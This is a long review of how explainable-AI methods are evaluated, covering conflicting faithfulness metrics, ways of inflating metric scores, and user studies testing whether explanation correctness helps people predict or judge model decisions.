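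A positive correlation between two metrics can mean that they disagree, if a high score is good on one and bad on the other. This applies to the most-important-first and least-important-first tests, which had positive correlations of 0.16 to 0.77. If these correlations use the raw scores, a method tended to do badly on one test for the same images where it did well on the other. One possible reason is that some images are fragile, so the output falls quickly whichever pixels are changed first. The two metrics would then partly measure the image rather than the explanation.

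Haufe and colleagues note that metrics rank explanation methods inconsistently, citing *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023). That paper introduced MetaQuantus, a tool for identifying reliable metrics.

The 2026 results for tabular data show no sign that the problem has gone away. Kernel SHAP beat LIME on the single-feature correlation in all ten bands, but LIME beat Kernel SHAP on selectivity in eight of them. However, the three attribution methods' selectivity scores never differed by more than about 0.04 within a band, even where their single-feature correlations differed by more than 0.9. Either all three ranked the features about equally well, or selectivity can't distinguish between them. Scoring random attributions would help to settle this, because if they also got about the same selectivity, the metric would be the problem.

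Metrics for written explanations also conflict. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two pass-or-fail faithfulness metrics to language models' explanations of their answers to common-sense questions. On average, the metrics disagreed on 48% of cases, about as often as two coin tosses would. The rate ranged from 36% for one model to 54% for another. These explanations are sentences, so the result doesn't carry over directly to attributions.

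Shanklin and colleagues argue that two sound criteria can test different claims, so disagreement alone doesn't show that either metric is wrong. When attribution methods conflict, Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both explain the same output, split the input into the same features and use the same baseline. An evaluator can run the same checks on metrics. If two metrics still conflict, the best way to choose between them is to test them on cases with known answers.

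Agreement can also be misleading. Two metrics that make the same unrealistic change to an input may agree because they share the fault.

### Raising the score without improving the explanation

Pereira and colleagues suspect that feature ablation's high scores, 0.81 to 0.94, mostly reflect a procedure it shares with the metric, single-feature correlation. Both replace one feature at a time and record the change in output. If they use the same replacement value, the metric compares the attribution with itself, so the score has to be 1.

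An explanation can therefore get a perfect score by reporting the results of the metric's own test. For the fraud model, those results are 0 for location, 0 for device and 0.3 for night, which is the attribution that leaves out the main reason. An attribution method that learns from deletion and insertion scores, like the one described earlier, gets the same advantage in a more complicated way.

An explanation method can score highly without access to the model. The edge detector in Tomsett and colleagues' study scored best on the least-important-first test because it marks flat areas of colour as unimportant, and filling those areas with the average colour removes little that the network could use. It did badly on the most-important-first test and the single-feature correlation, so using several metrics would have revealed its weakness. Stability is just as easy to fake, because a method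 that gives every feature the same importance for every input produces explanations that never change.

Developers can also tune the metric instead of the explanation. Haufe and colleagues cite a 2024 warning by Stefan Blücher and colleagues that developers could make their own method look especially faithful by choosing a suitable metric. The change of winner from input times gradient to SHAP shows that a small change to the metric can be enough. Suppose ten attribution methods are equally good and the developer of one tries 11 baselines, as many as Picard and colleagues used. If each baseline produced an independent random winner, the developer's method would have a 1 − 0.9¹¹, or 69%, chance of coming first at least once. Real baselines aren't independent, so the true figure would differ, but readers of a paper that reports only the winning setting can't see the other ten attempts.

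The best protection is to choose the metric and its settings before seeing any results. It also helps to add a second metric that wasn't used to design the explanation, preferably one that changes the input in a different way. For images, including an edge detector in the comparison takes almost no extra work.

### What a faithfulness score leaves unproved

Haufe and colleagues argue that even a metric that works as intended can't support the conclusions people usually want from an explanation.

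People use attributions to check models and data for faults, make scientific discoveries and decide what to change in the world. Some researchers argue that all three uses require the statistical association property, which means that any feature a method marks as important must be statistically associated with the true outcome. The gradient, LIME, integrated gradients, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations can all violate this property because they can give importance to suppressor variables, which lack this association.

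In the blood-pressure example, such a method marks age as important. The model makes more mistakes when age is removed, so the attribution passes removal tests and looks faithful. A doctor who reads it may wrongly conclude that the disease is linked to age. An auditor could make a similar mistake on seeing that sex is important to a hiring model. The model may be using sex to discriminate or to correct another feature for differences between men and women, and the attribution looks the same either way.

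The metrics of Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez conflict with the association property. The association property requires an explanation to give age zero importance, but under non-sensitivity that is an error because the model's output depends on age.

A defender of faithfulness metrics can answer that the attribution is right and the doctor has misread it. Faithfulness concerns the model, and the model does use age. An explanation that left age out would be false, and would do harm if a patient's age were recorded wrongly. Haufe and colleagues concede that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, and that a developer who wants to delete unused columns may need that list. But they question what "using" a feature means when the output doesn't vary with age across real patients.

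Both sides are right, because they mean different changes. If a clerk types in the wrong age group, the blood-pressure model's output moves by 20 points. If a patient grows older, their blood-pressure reading also rises and the output stays the same. A removal test changes only the record, as the clerk's error does, so its results support claims about the record but not about ageing.

The association property isn't necessary for every discovery. Haufe and colleagues mention that researchers hope to discover diseases that depend on an interaction between genes. Suppose a disease affects all those, and only those, who carry exactly one of two gene variants, and half the population carries each variant, independently of the other. Half the carriers of each variant fall ill, and so do half the non-carriers, so neither variant is associated with the disease by itself. A method with the property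 would have to call both unimportant, although together they determine who falls ill. This exact balance is rare in practice. The property also doesn't guarantee anything about the model, since a method could satisfy it by testing each column for an association with the outcome and never running the model.

Their broader proposal doesn't depend on that property. They want developers to start from what a particular user needs to know, define a correct answer formally, and only then design a method and test it on data where the answer is known. A sound faithfulness metric may be enough for a hospital that wants to know which form fields its staff must enter correctly. But if the hospital wants to find out whether age affects the disease, it needs to know how age, blood pressure and illness are related in patients, and it can't learn that from the model's responses to altered records.

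## Whether scores predict what people understand

People may learn nothing from an explanation that scores well for faithfulness. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez propose choosing explanations by their scores before showing them to participants. This only works if the scores correlate with how well people perform.

Some researchers ask people to rate an explanation, some ask them to predict the model's output, and some measure whether the explanation helps them make better decisions. The refused loan applicant might be satisfied with her list of reasons but not know whether the bank would accept her brother. A loan officer might predict every refusal the model makes and still not notice which ones are mistakes. A metric can therefore correlate with one of these outcomes and not with the others.

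### Predicting the model's decisions

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set how correct the explanations were instead of estimating it with a metric. They showed 200 people curves of 200 time points. Each curve combined a random walk, which wanders up and down by chance, with one feature 30 points long, either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B). The random walk had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so the real feature was hard to find by eye. A heatmap highlighted the stretch that an AI had supposedly used. It showed only the location, so participants still had to work out that a peak there meant A and a valley meant B.

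Baer and colleagues did not use an actual AI. They generated each curve from its class, so they knew exactly which part a correct explanation should highlight. They made worse explanations by sliding the highlighted stretch sideways until it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the real feature. Each participant saw heatmaps at only one of the four levels, counting full coverage. Everyone practised on 20 curves, seeing the supposed AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would get half of them right on average.

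| Overlap with the real feature | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Participants who named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

An accuracy of 0.690 is about 14 correct answers out of 20, and 0.525 is between 10 and 11.

#### The planned comparisons

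Before collecting any data, Baer and colleagues registered five comparisons between groups, with two tests for each. They used one test to look for any drop in accuracy and the other to check whether they could rule out a drop of 0.10 or more, which is two extra mistakes in 20. They needed both because failing to find a drop doesn't prove there wasn't one.

| Change in overlap | Drop in accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
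|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | 0.066 | −0.017 to 0.148 | Inconclusive |
| 100% to 70% | 0.146 | 0.070 to 0.222 | Meaningful reduction |
| 100% to 55% | 0.165 | 0.090 to 0.240 | Meaningful reduction |
| 85% to 70% | 0.081 | 0.019 to 0.142 | Meaningful reduction |
| 70% to 55% | 0.019 | −0.032 to 0.070 | No meaningful difference |

For the step from 100% to 85%, the interval runs from a slight improvement to almost three extra mistakes in 20. So the experiment doesn't show whether a slightly wrong explanation is as good as a perfect one. Baer and colleagues consider differences of this size plausible between real explanation methods, so this is probably the comparison developers would most like settled.

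"Meaningful reduction" means only that accuracy fell and that the fall may be as large as 0.10. The estimated drop from 85% to 70% is 0.081, below that margin.

Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% overlap, below which further errors in the explanation make little difference. The last row has a simpler reading, which is that accuracy had little room left to fall. At 70% overlap, participants averaged 0.544, only 0.044 better than guessing, so their accuracy could not fall by another 0.10 unless worse heatmaps pushed them below chance. The first two steps also lowered accuracy by similar amounts (0.066 and 0.081), so the results fit a steady decline that stops when people are almost guessing. On an easier task, the step from 70% to 55% might make a large difference.

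#### Some people learned the rule and others didn't

The 51 participants who saw perfect heatmaps averaged 0.690, but few of them scored close to that. Of the 51, 23 got at least 16 of 20 answers right, which someone guessing would do about once in 170 attempts. Many of the rest stayed near chance. If the other 28 were all guessing, the 23 must have averaged about 0.92.

At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody scored above 0.75. Guessing on 20 questions produces a standard deviation of 0.112, and the 55% group's was 0.125, so its scores look much like guesses. Worse explanations therefore reduced the number of people who understood, rather than just lowering everyone's score by a few points.

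Baer and colleagues can't explain why so many people failed with perfect heatmaps. One clue is that, when asked after the test what pattern the AI used, six people in the 100% group described only the heatmap and not the curve beneath it. Across all four groups, 23 people did this. Some of them may not have understood what a heatmap is for, and a more faithful heatmap wouldn't fix that.

Answers to the same question showed that people can predict the AI without being able to name its rule. Of the 23 successful predictors in the 100% group, 12 named the peaks and valleys, nine named something else, and two reported no pattern. In the 85% group, 17 people named the rule, but only eight of them got 16 or more predictions right.

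Part of this mismatch may be noise, because an abstract shape is hard to describe in a sentence and a coder may give credit for a passing mention of "peaks". But people may also have learned to associate a highlighted shape with a label without forming a rule. That would matter for a bank, where an employee who can predict the model's refusals but misunderstands the reasons for them would give a regulator the wrong explanation.

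#### How strong a correlation to expect

The experiment tests whether correctness affects understanding, not whether any metric measures correctness. Baer and colleagues defined correctness as overlap with a known region because they couldn't set the score of a perturbation metric, such as deletion, to an exact level. An overlap of 85% therefore does not correspond to a deletion score of 0.85. Even at 55% overlap, the highlighted stretch covers the middle of the feature, so deleting it might destroy most of a peak and give the heatmap a good score.

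Real attributions also have errors other than sideways shifts. Every group saw a heatmap, so we can't tell from these results whether a heatmap with 70% overlap is worse than no heatmap.

The data show that a real effect can produce a weak correlation. The published means and standard deviations imply a correlation of about 0.35 between the overlap and a participant's accuracy, though the paper doesn't calculate it. The correlation is low because accuracy varies so much within each group. Averaging accuracy within each group first, then correlating the four averages with the overlap, gives 0.98.

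A real metric would do worse because it only estimates correctness. If its scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true correctness, and its errors were unrelated to how people perform, its correlation with individual accuracy would be about 0.17. Someone who found that figure might conclude that faithfulness doesn't help people, even though it does in this example.

### Comparing existing explanation methods

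Most earlier studies scored existing explanation methods with metrics, then checked whether people did better with the high-scoring ones. In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019), Biessmann and Refiano reported that metrics computed without people did not rank the methods consistently and did not reflect how useful the explanations were to people. Their later paper, *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning* (2021), has a similar conclusion in its full title: metrics that involve people don't correlate with metrics that don't.

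Julien Colin and colleagues used forward simulation in 2022. Their participants saw saliency maps (attributions drawn as heat maps over an image) alongside a model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new images. As Baer and colleagues recount, faithfulness scores had no clear link with how well people predicted. In some datasets, people who saw the more faithful maps predicted less accurately, possibly because those maps were also more complex.

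Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared ratings, predictions and metrics in one experiment with 166 graduates in information or communication technology (168 in the methods section). Each participant saw one kind of map: Grad-CAM, which colours broad regions of the image; guided backpropagation, which mostly traces edges; or LIME, which cuts out patches.

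The model was ResNet50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. For each of 12 classes, participants studied three images with their maps and estimated how often the network was right about that class. They then judged which of six more images it would classify correctly.

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
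| Average error in estimating the network's accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (low is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (high is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Monotonicity, as a correlation (high is better) | 0.734 | 0.830 | 0.486 |

Guided backpropagation did best on four of the study's seven metrics, and Kares and colleagues had predicted that it would also help people most. But people who saw Grad-CAM gave the best estimates, and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the groups.

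The differences between the groups are small, though. In predictions about single images, Grad-CAM's lead over guided backpropagation wasn't statistically significant, and error rates of 37% to 40% are not much better than guessing. Grad-CAM may also have done better partly because its display was easier to read. Its maps lay over a clear copy of the photograph, whereas LIME's copy was faint and guided backpropagation had none, although everyone could see the original image above the map.

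#### Twelve classes, many participants

Kares and colleagues also checked, for each kind of map, whether people made better estimates for classes whose maps had better scores. Of the 21 combinations of metric and map, twelve showed a statistically significant relationship, but in seven of those the better score went with worse estimates. For guided backpropagation, for example, higher monotonicity went with larger errors. The study used Arya and colleagues' version of monotonicity, so this result doesn't apply directly to the Nguyen metric. Deletion and a localisation metric each worked as expected for two of the three kinds of map. The localisation metric measures how much of the map's total importance falls inside a box that people have drawn around the object.

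Even the results in the expected direction need caution, because there were only 12 classes. Everyone who saw the same kind of map for a class saw the same three maps, so testing more people adds no new metric scores. The analysis allowed for differences between participants but apparently not for differences between classes. If one class was odd for some unrelated reason, about 55 people's answers would reflect that oddity and be counted as strong evidence.

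Deletion could seem to predict understanding even if nobody used the maps. Suppose everyone ignored them and always guessed that the network was right 80% of the time. Their error would be zero for a class on which it is right 80% of the time and 30 points for a class on which it is right half the time. If the maps for harder classes also scored worse on deletion, worse scores would go with larger errors. Deletion depends partly on the network's confidence, so its scores may well vary with the difficulty of the class.

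Existing methods also differ in things other than faithfulness, such as colour, detail and the size of the highlighted regions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of faithfulness. Baer and colleagues add that the methods' scores often differ only slightly. A weak correlation between scores and understanding in such a study is a good reason not to assume that the best-scoring method will help people most. But it can't show that the metric measures faithfulness badly, because people could understand a less faithful map better if it is easier to read.

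#### Typical and varied examples

Sets of examples need their own tests, because a heatmap experiment can't show whether people learn more from varied examples than from typical ones. In a 2022 study of a related question, Ulrike Kuhl, André Artelt and Barbara Hammer found that people doing an abstract task learned better from counterfactuals that were as close as possible to the original case than from "plausible" ones, which a program kept close to real data. So people don't necessarily learn more from examples that look more typical of the data.

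The bank's examples could be used to test the diversity score directly. One group of people would see the three near-copies of the refused applicant, and another would see the three varied applicants. Both groups would then predict the bank's decision for new applicants, such as someone who earns $70,000 and owes $45,000. The bank's formula gives that person a score of 0.75, so the bank refuses them.

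Someone who has seen only the near-copies might expect the high income to be enough for approval. The varied set includes a refused applicant with an income of $60,000 and a debt of $40,000, which suggests that income alone may not be enough. If diversity is a good proxy for broadness, the varied set should help most with applicants unlike the original one. It might help less with applicants who closely resemble her, so the test would need both kinds.

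### Rating the explanation

People can feel they understand a model even when they can't predict it. Baer and colleagues asked participants whether they understood how the AI works. In the group with perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed that they did, as did 40% and 37% in the groups with 70% and 55% overlap, although nobody in those two groups predicted well. Participants' ratings of the explanation correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43 when the heatmaps were perfect, but the correlations were mostly close to zero when they weren't.

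Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, compared people's ratings of counterfactual explanations with metric scores. They trained models on three datasets to predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese a person is, and whether a patient has heart disease. The study used 85 counterfactuals, all generated by one method. The 167 participants, most of whom had no special expertise, rated 12 each, so every counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings.

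Participants judged whether the model's prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The answers were so closely related that Liedeker and colleagues averaged them into a single quality score. They compared the ratings with seven metrics:

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | Number of features that changed |
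| Proximity | Distance from the original case |
| Closeness | Average distance to the five nearest training examples |
| Diversity | How unrelated the changed features are to one another |
| Oracle score | The model's probability for the new class multiplied by a second model's |
| Trust score | Distance to the nearest other class divided by distance to the predicted class |
| Completeness | Share of the five most important features' total importance that belongs to changed features |

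Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the overall quality score (*r* = 0.307), and it accounted for about 9% of the variation in quality. The other six correlations were weaker than 0.1.

#### Opposite results for mushrooms and obesity

Some correlations within individual datasets were stronger than the pooled ones, but they ran in opposite directions. For mushrooms, diversity, sparsity, proximity and closeness correlated negatively with several ratings, between −0.38 and −0.64. For obesity, diversity, trust score and completeness correlated positively with several ratings, between 0.37 and 0.52. For heart disease, no metric correlated significantly with any rating. Pooling the datasets can cancel out opposing correlations, such as those for diversity in the mushroom and obesity data.

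Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred small changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive explanations for obesity. But their rating scale runs from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and they don't report reversing it before computing the correlations. If they didn't, the sign of every correlation means the opposite, and a higher trust score went with worse ratings. The results for the two datasets would still disagree either way.

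"Diversity" here measures how unrelated the features that change within one counterfactual are. If the bank's counterfactual changed the applicant's income and her payslip total, which always match, its diversity would be zero. Changing her income and an unrelated feature would give a value near one. Because diversity doesn't measure the spread of a set of examples, the mushroom result doesn't mean that people dislike varied examples.

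#### What the study could have missed

With 25 or 30 counterfactuals per dataset, Liedeker and colleagues could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. A study with 30 counterfactuals would detect a true correlation of 0.3 only about one time in three. They argue that a metric with a correlation below 0.3 would be of little practical use. That is reasonable if the metric is meant to replace human ratings, but the correlations the study failed to detect may not be zero.

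The counterfactuals also received similar overall quality ratings (standard deviation 0.22 on a four-point scale). With so little variation, random disagreement between raters hides much of any relationship that exists.

Combining the metrics didn't help. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of predictive model and scored the predictions with R². A perfect prediction scores 1, always predicting the average rating scores about 0, and anything worse is negative. Linear models averaged −1.25, and even random forests, the best kind, averaged −0.47.

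Liedeker and colleagues show one example in detail, satisfaction with the heart disease counterfactuals, where the best random forest used three metrics and scored 0.33. That figure is probably optimistic because it is the best of 127 attempts. The negative scores are also hard to interpret, because each model was trained on only 20 to 24 counterfactuals, using up to seven metrics. With so little data, a model can easily fit accidental patterns and then predict worse than the average would.

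A more basic limit is that the study provides hardly any evidence about faithfulness metrics. All 85 counterfactuals changed the model's prediction, so none was false in that respect. Most of the seven metrics measure the size or realism of the change to the input, and only completeness depends on which features are important to the model's prediction. The weak correlations are still evidence against using these scores to predict ratings.

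Even a perfect faithfulness metric might correlate weakly with human ratings, because people may rate a plausible explanation above a true one, as in the earlier postcode example. A strong correlation also wouldn't prove that a metric measures faithfulness. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, 2026) describes a score built from a dataset of human judgements to predict which explanations people prefer. Such a score can match people's preferences closely and still fail to detect a false explanation that they like.

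### Making better decisions

There is better evidence that plainly wrong explanations harm decisions. Baer and colleagues summarise three experiments in which researchers deliberately varied the correctness of the explanations. Morrison and colleagues (2024) asked people to identify birds with an AI's help, and they got fewer right when the explanations were wrong, especially if they weren't experts. Spitzer and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with architectural styles, and their participants also did worse when they later worked without the AI. Cabitza and colleagues (2024) reported the same pattern for logic puzzles.

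These experiments compared correct explanations with clearly incorrect ones, so they don't show what happens when a faithfulness score rises from 0.80 to 0.85. They also measured people's task accuracy, which a wrong explanation could lower by damaging trust in the AI without changing how well people understand it.

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021; a different team from the one behind the 2020 metrics) found no relationship between metric scores and the joint accuracy of people and an AI in image classification. As Baer and colleagues note, people often succeeded even when the heatmap highlighted the wrong place, which suggests that they recognised what was in the picture on their own. In such a task, even a faithful explanation has little chance to affect the result.

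*How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies, reports that saliency maps can improve human performance, but that studies often find no effect or even worse performance. Benefits were less common when the task was about the image than when it was about the AI.

The possible gain can also be too small for a study to detect. If a bank's model is right about 90% of applications, a loan officer who always follows it is also right 90% of the time, whether or not she sees an explanation. If a more faithful explanation lets her catch two of the model's ten mistakes in every 100 applications, and she never overrules a correct decision, her accuracy rises only to 92%. To detect that difference reliably, a study would need about 3,200 independent decisions with the better explanation and as many without it. A smaller study would probably miss the improvement.

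A faithful explanation can also lead people to opposite decisions. For the husky classifier from earlier, a faithful heatmap highlights the snow. Someone who knows dogs will see that the model is using the wrong evidence and ignore its answer, but someone who doesn't may conclude that snow identifies a husky and start making the model's mistakes. The average effect on their decisions could be zero, even though the heatmap was faithful in both cases.

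Baer and colleagues couldn't test whether people notice when a faithful explanation reveals a flawed model, which is what the loan officer needs to do. Their imaginary AI was always right, so a correct explanation of the AI was also a correct explanation of the task. They suggest an experiment that would test this by varying the AI's correctness and the explanation's correctness separately.

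## Choosing between a metric and a human study

Faithfulness scores often fail to predict what people understand, but human studies can't check everything either. A bank might find that its loan officers make better decisions with an explanation and still not know whether the explanation is true.

### What people can't judge

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement should not be used to evaluate faithfulness. Someone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. People can judge plausibility instead. They also object to scoring explanations against reasons that people have marked as correct, because those reasons show what the model should have done, and an explanation also has to account for wrong predictions.

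They extend the argument to how well people perform by imagining a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking explanations and so make better decisions. Suppose the model sorts film reviews into positive and negative and is right 80% of the time. A user who always accepts its answer is right equally often, but one who rejects the answer whenever punctuation is highlighted is always right. Yet the highlighted words have nothing to do with the model's reasons. A removal test would show this, because deleting the highlighted words would change the output no more, on average, than deleting other words of the same kind.

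Real systems are unlikely to be this extreme, since a program that could detect the model's errors could just warn users about them. But Jacovi and Goldberg point out that users benefit from any correlation between how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right.

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, calls an explanation "descriptive" if it is as faithful as its format allows, and "persuasive" if it gives up some faithfulness to suit the user. People trust and understand models better when the models match their expectations, so at some point explanations start to score higher in a human study for agreeing with the user's mistakes. Herman worries that if explanations that fit people's biases get the best results, researchers across the field will publish and copy them without knowing why they did well.

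Researchers also have practical complaints about user studies. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) collects several from the literature: other researchers can rarely replicate or even compare the results, crowdsourcing platforms pay workers poorly, and participants favour simple explanations over ones that follow the network more closely. A metric costs little, and anyone with the model and the settings can rerun it.

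### An explanation is for someone

An account of a model doesn't count as an explanation if no user can follow it, however faithful it is. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, compare an explanation to a signal whose sender can't know it arrived until the receiver confirms it. They reject the common assumption that an explanation must be clear because it is short or uses ordinary language. They also cite evidence that domain experts can be vastly overconfident about how well they understand explanation methods they helped to create, so asking the designers doesn't help much either.

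An explanation's quality also depends on who gives it, who receives it and what the receiver wants to know. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez accept this, and they doubt that one computational benchmark could cover every method. The bank's explanation gets the same deletion score whether the reader is the applicant, a loan officer or a regulator, but testing it on each of them could give different results.

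Dembinsky and colleagues note that ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and with participants' cultural background, so a study of one group may not apply to another. This is a reason to test the intended users, even if it makes human results harder to use. If applicants and loan officers do need different explanations, a single score would hide that difference.

Jacovi and Goldberg's argument works best against studies that ask people whether an explanation looks right. It applies less to forward simulation, where participants predict the model's output instead of judging the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves describe forward simulation as a way to test explanations that can't make predictions on their own, because if people who follow the explanation reach different decisions from the model, something is wrong with the explanation.

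However, forward simulation can't settle whether an explanation is faithful. In the film-review example, a participant who sees that a review is positive and that its punctuation is highlighted can work out that the model labelled it "negative", so the false explanation passes the test. A true explanation can also fail, as in the experiment by Baer and colleagues, where many people stayed near chance even with perfect heatmaps.

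People are poor judges of faithfulness, but that doesn't mean metrics measure it well. The argument against human judges also doesn't apply to usefulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg agree is important to test with users.

Herman proposes that a developer first produce the most faithful explanation the chosen format allows and evaluate it with metrics, then adapt it to the user and test the adapted version on people. For example, the developer might fit a decision tree 40 levels deep and then cut it to 10. If the deep tree agreed with the model on 98% of cases and the short one on 90%, simplifying would have lowered agreement by eight percentage points, and the developer could ask whether users gained enough to justify the loss.

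### When a metric is enough

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functionally grounded evaluation most appropriate once earlier work, such as experiments with people, has validated the type of model or the proxy. They say it may also be appropriate when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. They list low cost as an advantage, but not as one of these conditions.

The validation condition is stricter than it sounds. In one of their examples, a researcher shows that a new method gives sparser explanations than its rivals. This is evidence of quality only if someone has shown that sparser explanations work better for people. By the same standard, the diversity score isn't yet a validated proxy for what people learn from examples, because Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tested it without participants. A faithfulness metric has to be validated on models whose reasons the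 evaluator already knows, since people can't supply the right answer.

A metric can reasonably stand in for a human study while an explanation method is still immature. For example, a researcher with a first prototype can use a score to find bugs before wasting participants' time. A bank that already sends its explanations to customers can't skip a human study for that reason.

Unlike the other conditions, the ethical one can rule out a human study without making the metric any better. Researchers should not give doctors deliberately false explanations while they treat patients, just to measure the harm. But they can often avoid this problem by redesigning the study, for example by using old cases whose outcomes are known.

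Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez offer their metrics for a more modest purpose, screening explanations before a user study. A screening metric only has to rank the useful explanations near the top, and doesn't have to predict how well people will do. But elsewhere in the paper they describe a bigger role, in which researchers use metrics to clarify what they should pursue to "optimize interpretability". Nauta and colleagues go further and see the most promise in training models to score well on explanation metrics. If developers do that, the metrics will influence which explanations exist, and researchers can only choose among those in a later study with people. Herman raises a similar worry about human evaluation, but here the bias would come from the metric.

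### How often researchers test with people

Published estimates of how many papers test explanations on people range from about 20% to under 1%, mostly because the surveys count different things.

Nauta and colleagues collected 606 papers from twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these papers, 312 introduced a new explanation method. About one in five of those 312 evaluated the method with users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked good.

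Suh and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. They read the 253 that also had a phrase suggesting a test with people, and set aside 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237 papers, 128 (54%) had tested an explanation on people. Those 128 are 0.7% of the 18,254 papers the search found.

The 0.7% is almost certainly too low. The second search looked for a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". It didn't include "study", so it would miss an abstract that mentions only a "user study". Baer and colleagues' abstract is one example, so the search would have missed their 200-participant experiment even if the paper had been in the database. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%, but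 Nauta and colleagues' figure is almost 30 times the original 0.7%.

The two surveys also cover different kinds of paper. Every paper Nauta and colleagues counted introduced a method, and a new method needs some evidence that it works. The larger survey includes any paper that matches its keywords, so it may include many that only apply an existing method to new data.

The number of studies is also a poor guide to their quality. Of the 128 papers with human tests, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and some of the others used only two or three experts. Suh and colleagues found that in many of the papers, researchers asked participants little more than whether they thought the explanation was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative.

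Neither survey shows how many papers should have tested with people and didn't. A paper needs participants if it claims to help doctors, but it may not if it claims only to have found a more faithful attribution method.

### Choosing the test by the question

Doshi-Velez and Kim write that an evaluation should match the contribution that a researcher claims. An evaluator can apply that rule as follows:

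1. Write down the sentence that the evaluation has to support, such as "these are the factors the model used" or "loan officers catch more errors with this explanation". Treat each such sentence as a separate question.
2. If the sentence is about the model, use a metric that has ranked explanations correctly on models with known reasons. If no metric has passed such a test, don't ask people to fill the gap. Report that nobody knows whether the explanation is faithful, or switch to a model simple enough to read.
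3. If the sentence says that people understand the model, test whether they can predict its outputs. Include a group that sees no explanation, because some people will predict well without one.
4. If the sentence says that people decide better, test the intended users on their real task, or on something as close to it as possible. Compare them with users who see the model's output but no explanation.
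5. If the question is which of many methods to use, remove the unfaithful ones with a metric, then test the best of the rest on people.
6. Before collecting any data, decide how large a difference would change the choice.

A bank may need to answer several of these questions. The law requires the reasons in an adverse action notice to be accurate, and the bank can't establish that by asking applicants. If the bank also advertises that its notices help applicants qualify next time, it needs evidence from applicants.

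#### When the score and the people disagree

If an explanation scores well for faithfulness but people learn nothing from it, the bank shouldn't immediately replace it with a less faithful one, because the problem may be the presentation. Some participants in Baer and colleagues' study described the heatmap and ignored the curve underneath, and clearer instructions might have helped them. The bank can change the wording, the colours or the number of factors, and test again. If it also changes the content, it has to run the metric again, since the new version may no longer be faithful.

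It is more dangerous when people do well with an explanation that scores badly. The evaluator should first check the metric, because the baseline or a pair of duplicate features might have lowered the score. If the metric passes those checks, the explanation is probably helping people for some reason other than its faithfulness, as with the highlighted punctuation. The bank could still use the explanation to help loan officers spot errors, if it tells them its purpose, but it couldn't list the highlighted factors as its reasons for refusing a loan.

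Jacovi and Goldberg show what can go wrong when nobody makes that distinction. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case. A study might find that judges liked such an explanation and even that they used it to predict the model's outputs well, but neither result would make it acceptable.

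A sensible way to use both results is to require a minimum level of faithfulness and then choose, among the explanations that reach it, the one that helps people most. Averaging them would be worse, because an explanation with 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.5 for people's accuracy would tie with one that had the two numbers reversed. If there are two possible outputs, people do no better with the first explanation than by guessing, even though it is faithful, while the second works well for people but may mislead them. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation of a complex model will ever be completely faithful, so the minimum can't be perfection. They want researchers to define when an explanation is faithful enough for a particular use.

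### What screening saves and what it can lose

Baer and colleagues paid each participant £3.00 for an estimated 20 minutes and aimed for 50 people per condition. With the same pay and group size, a team comparing twelve explanation methods could test all of them on people, or use a metric to pick three and test only those.

| | All twelve methods | Three methods after screening |
|---|---|---|
| People | 600 | 150 |
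| Payments | £1,800 | £450 |
| Participants' time | 200 hours | 50 hours |

These figures exclude the recruitment platform's fees and the researchers' time. A group without explanations would add 50 people and £150 to either plan.

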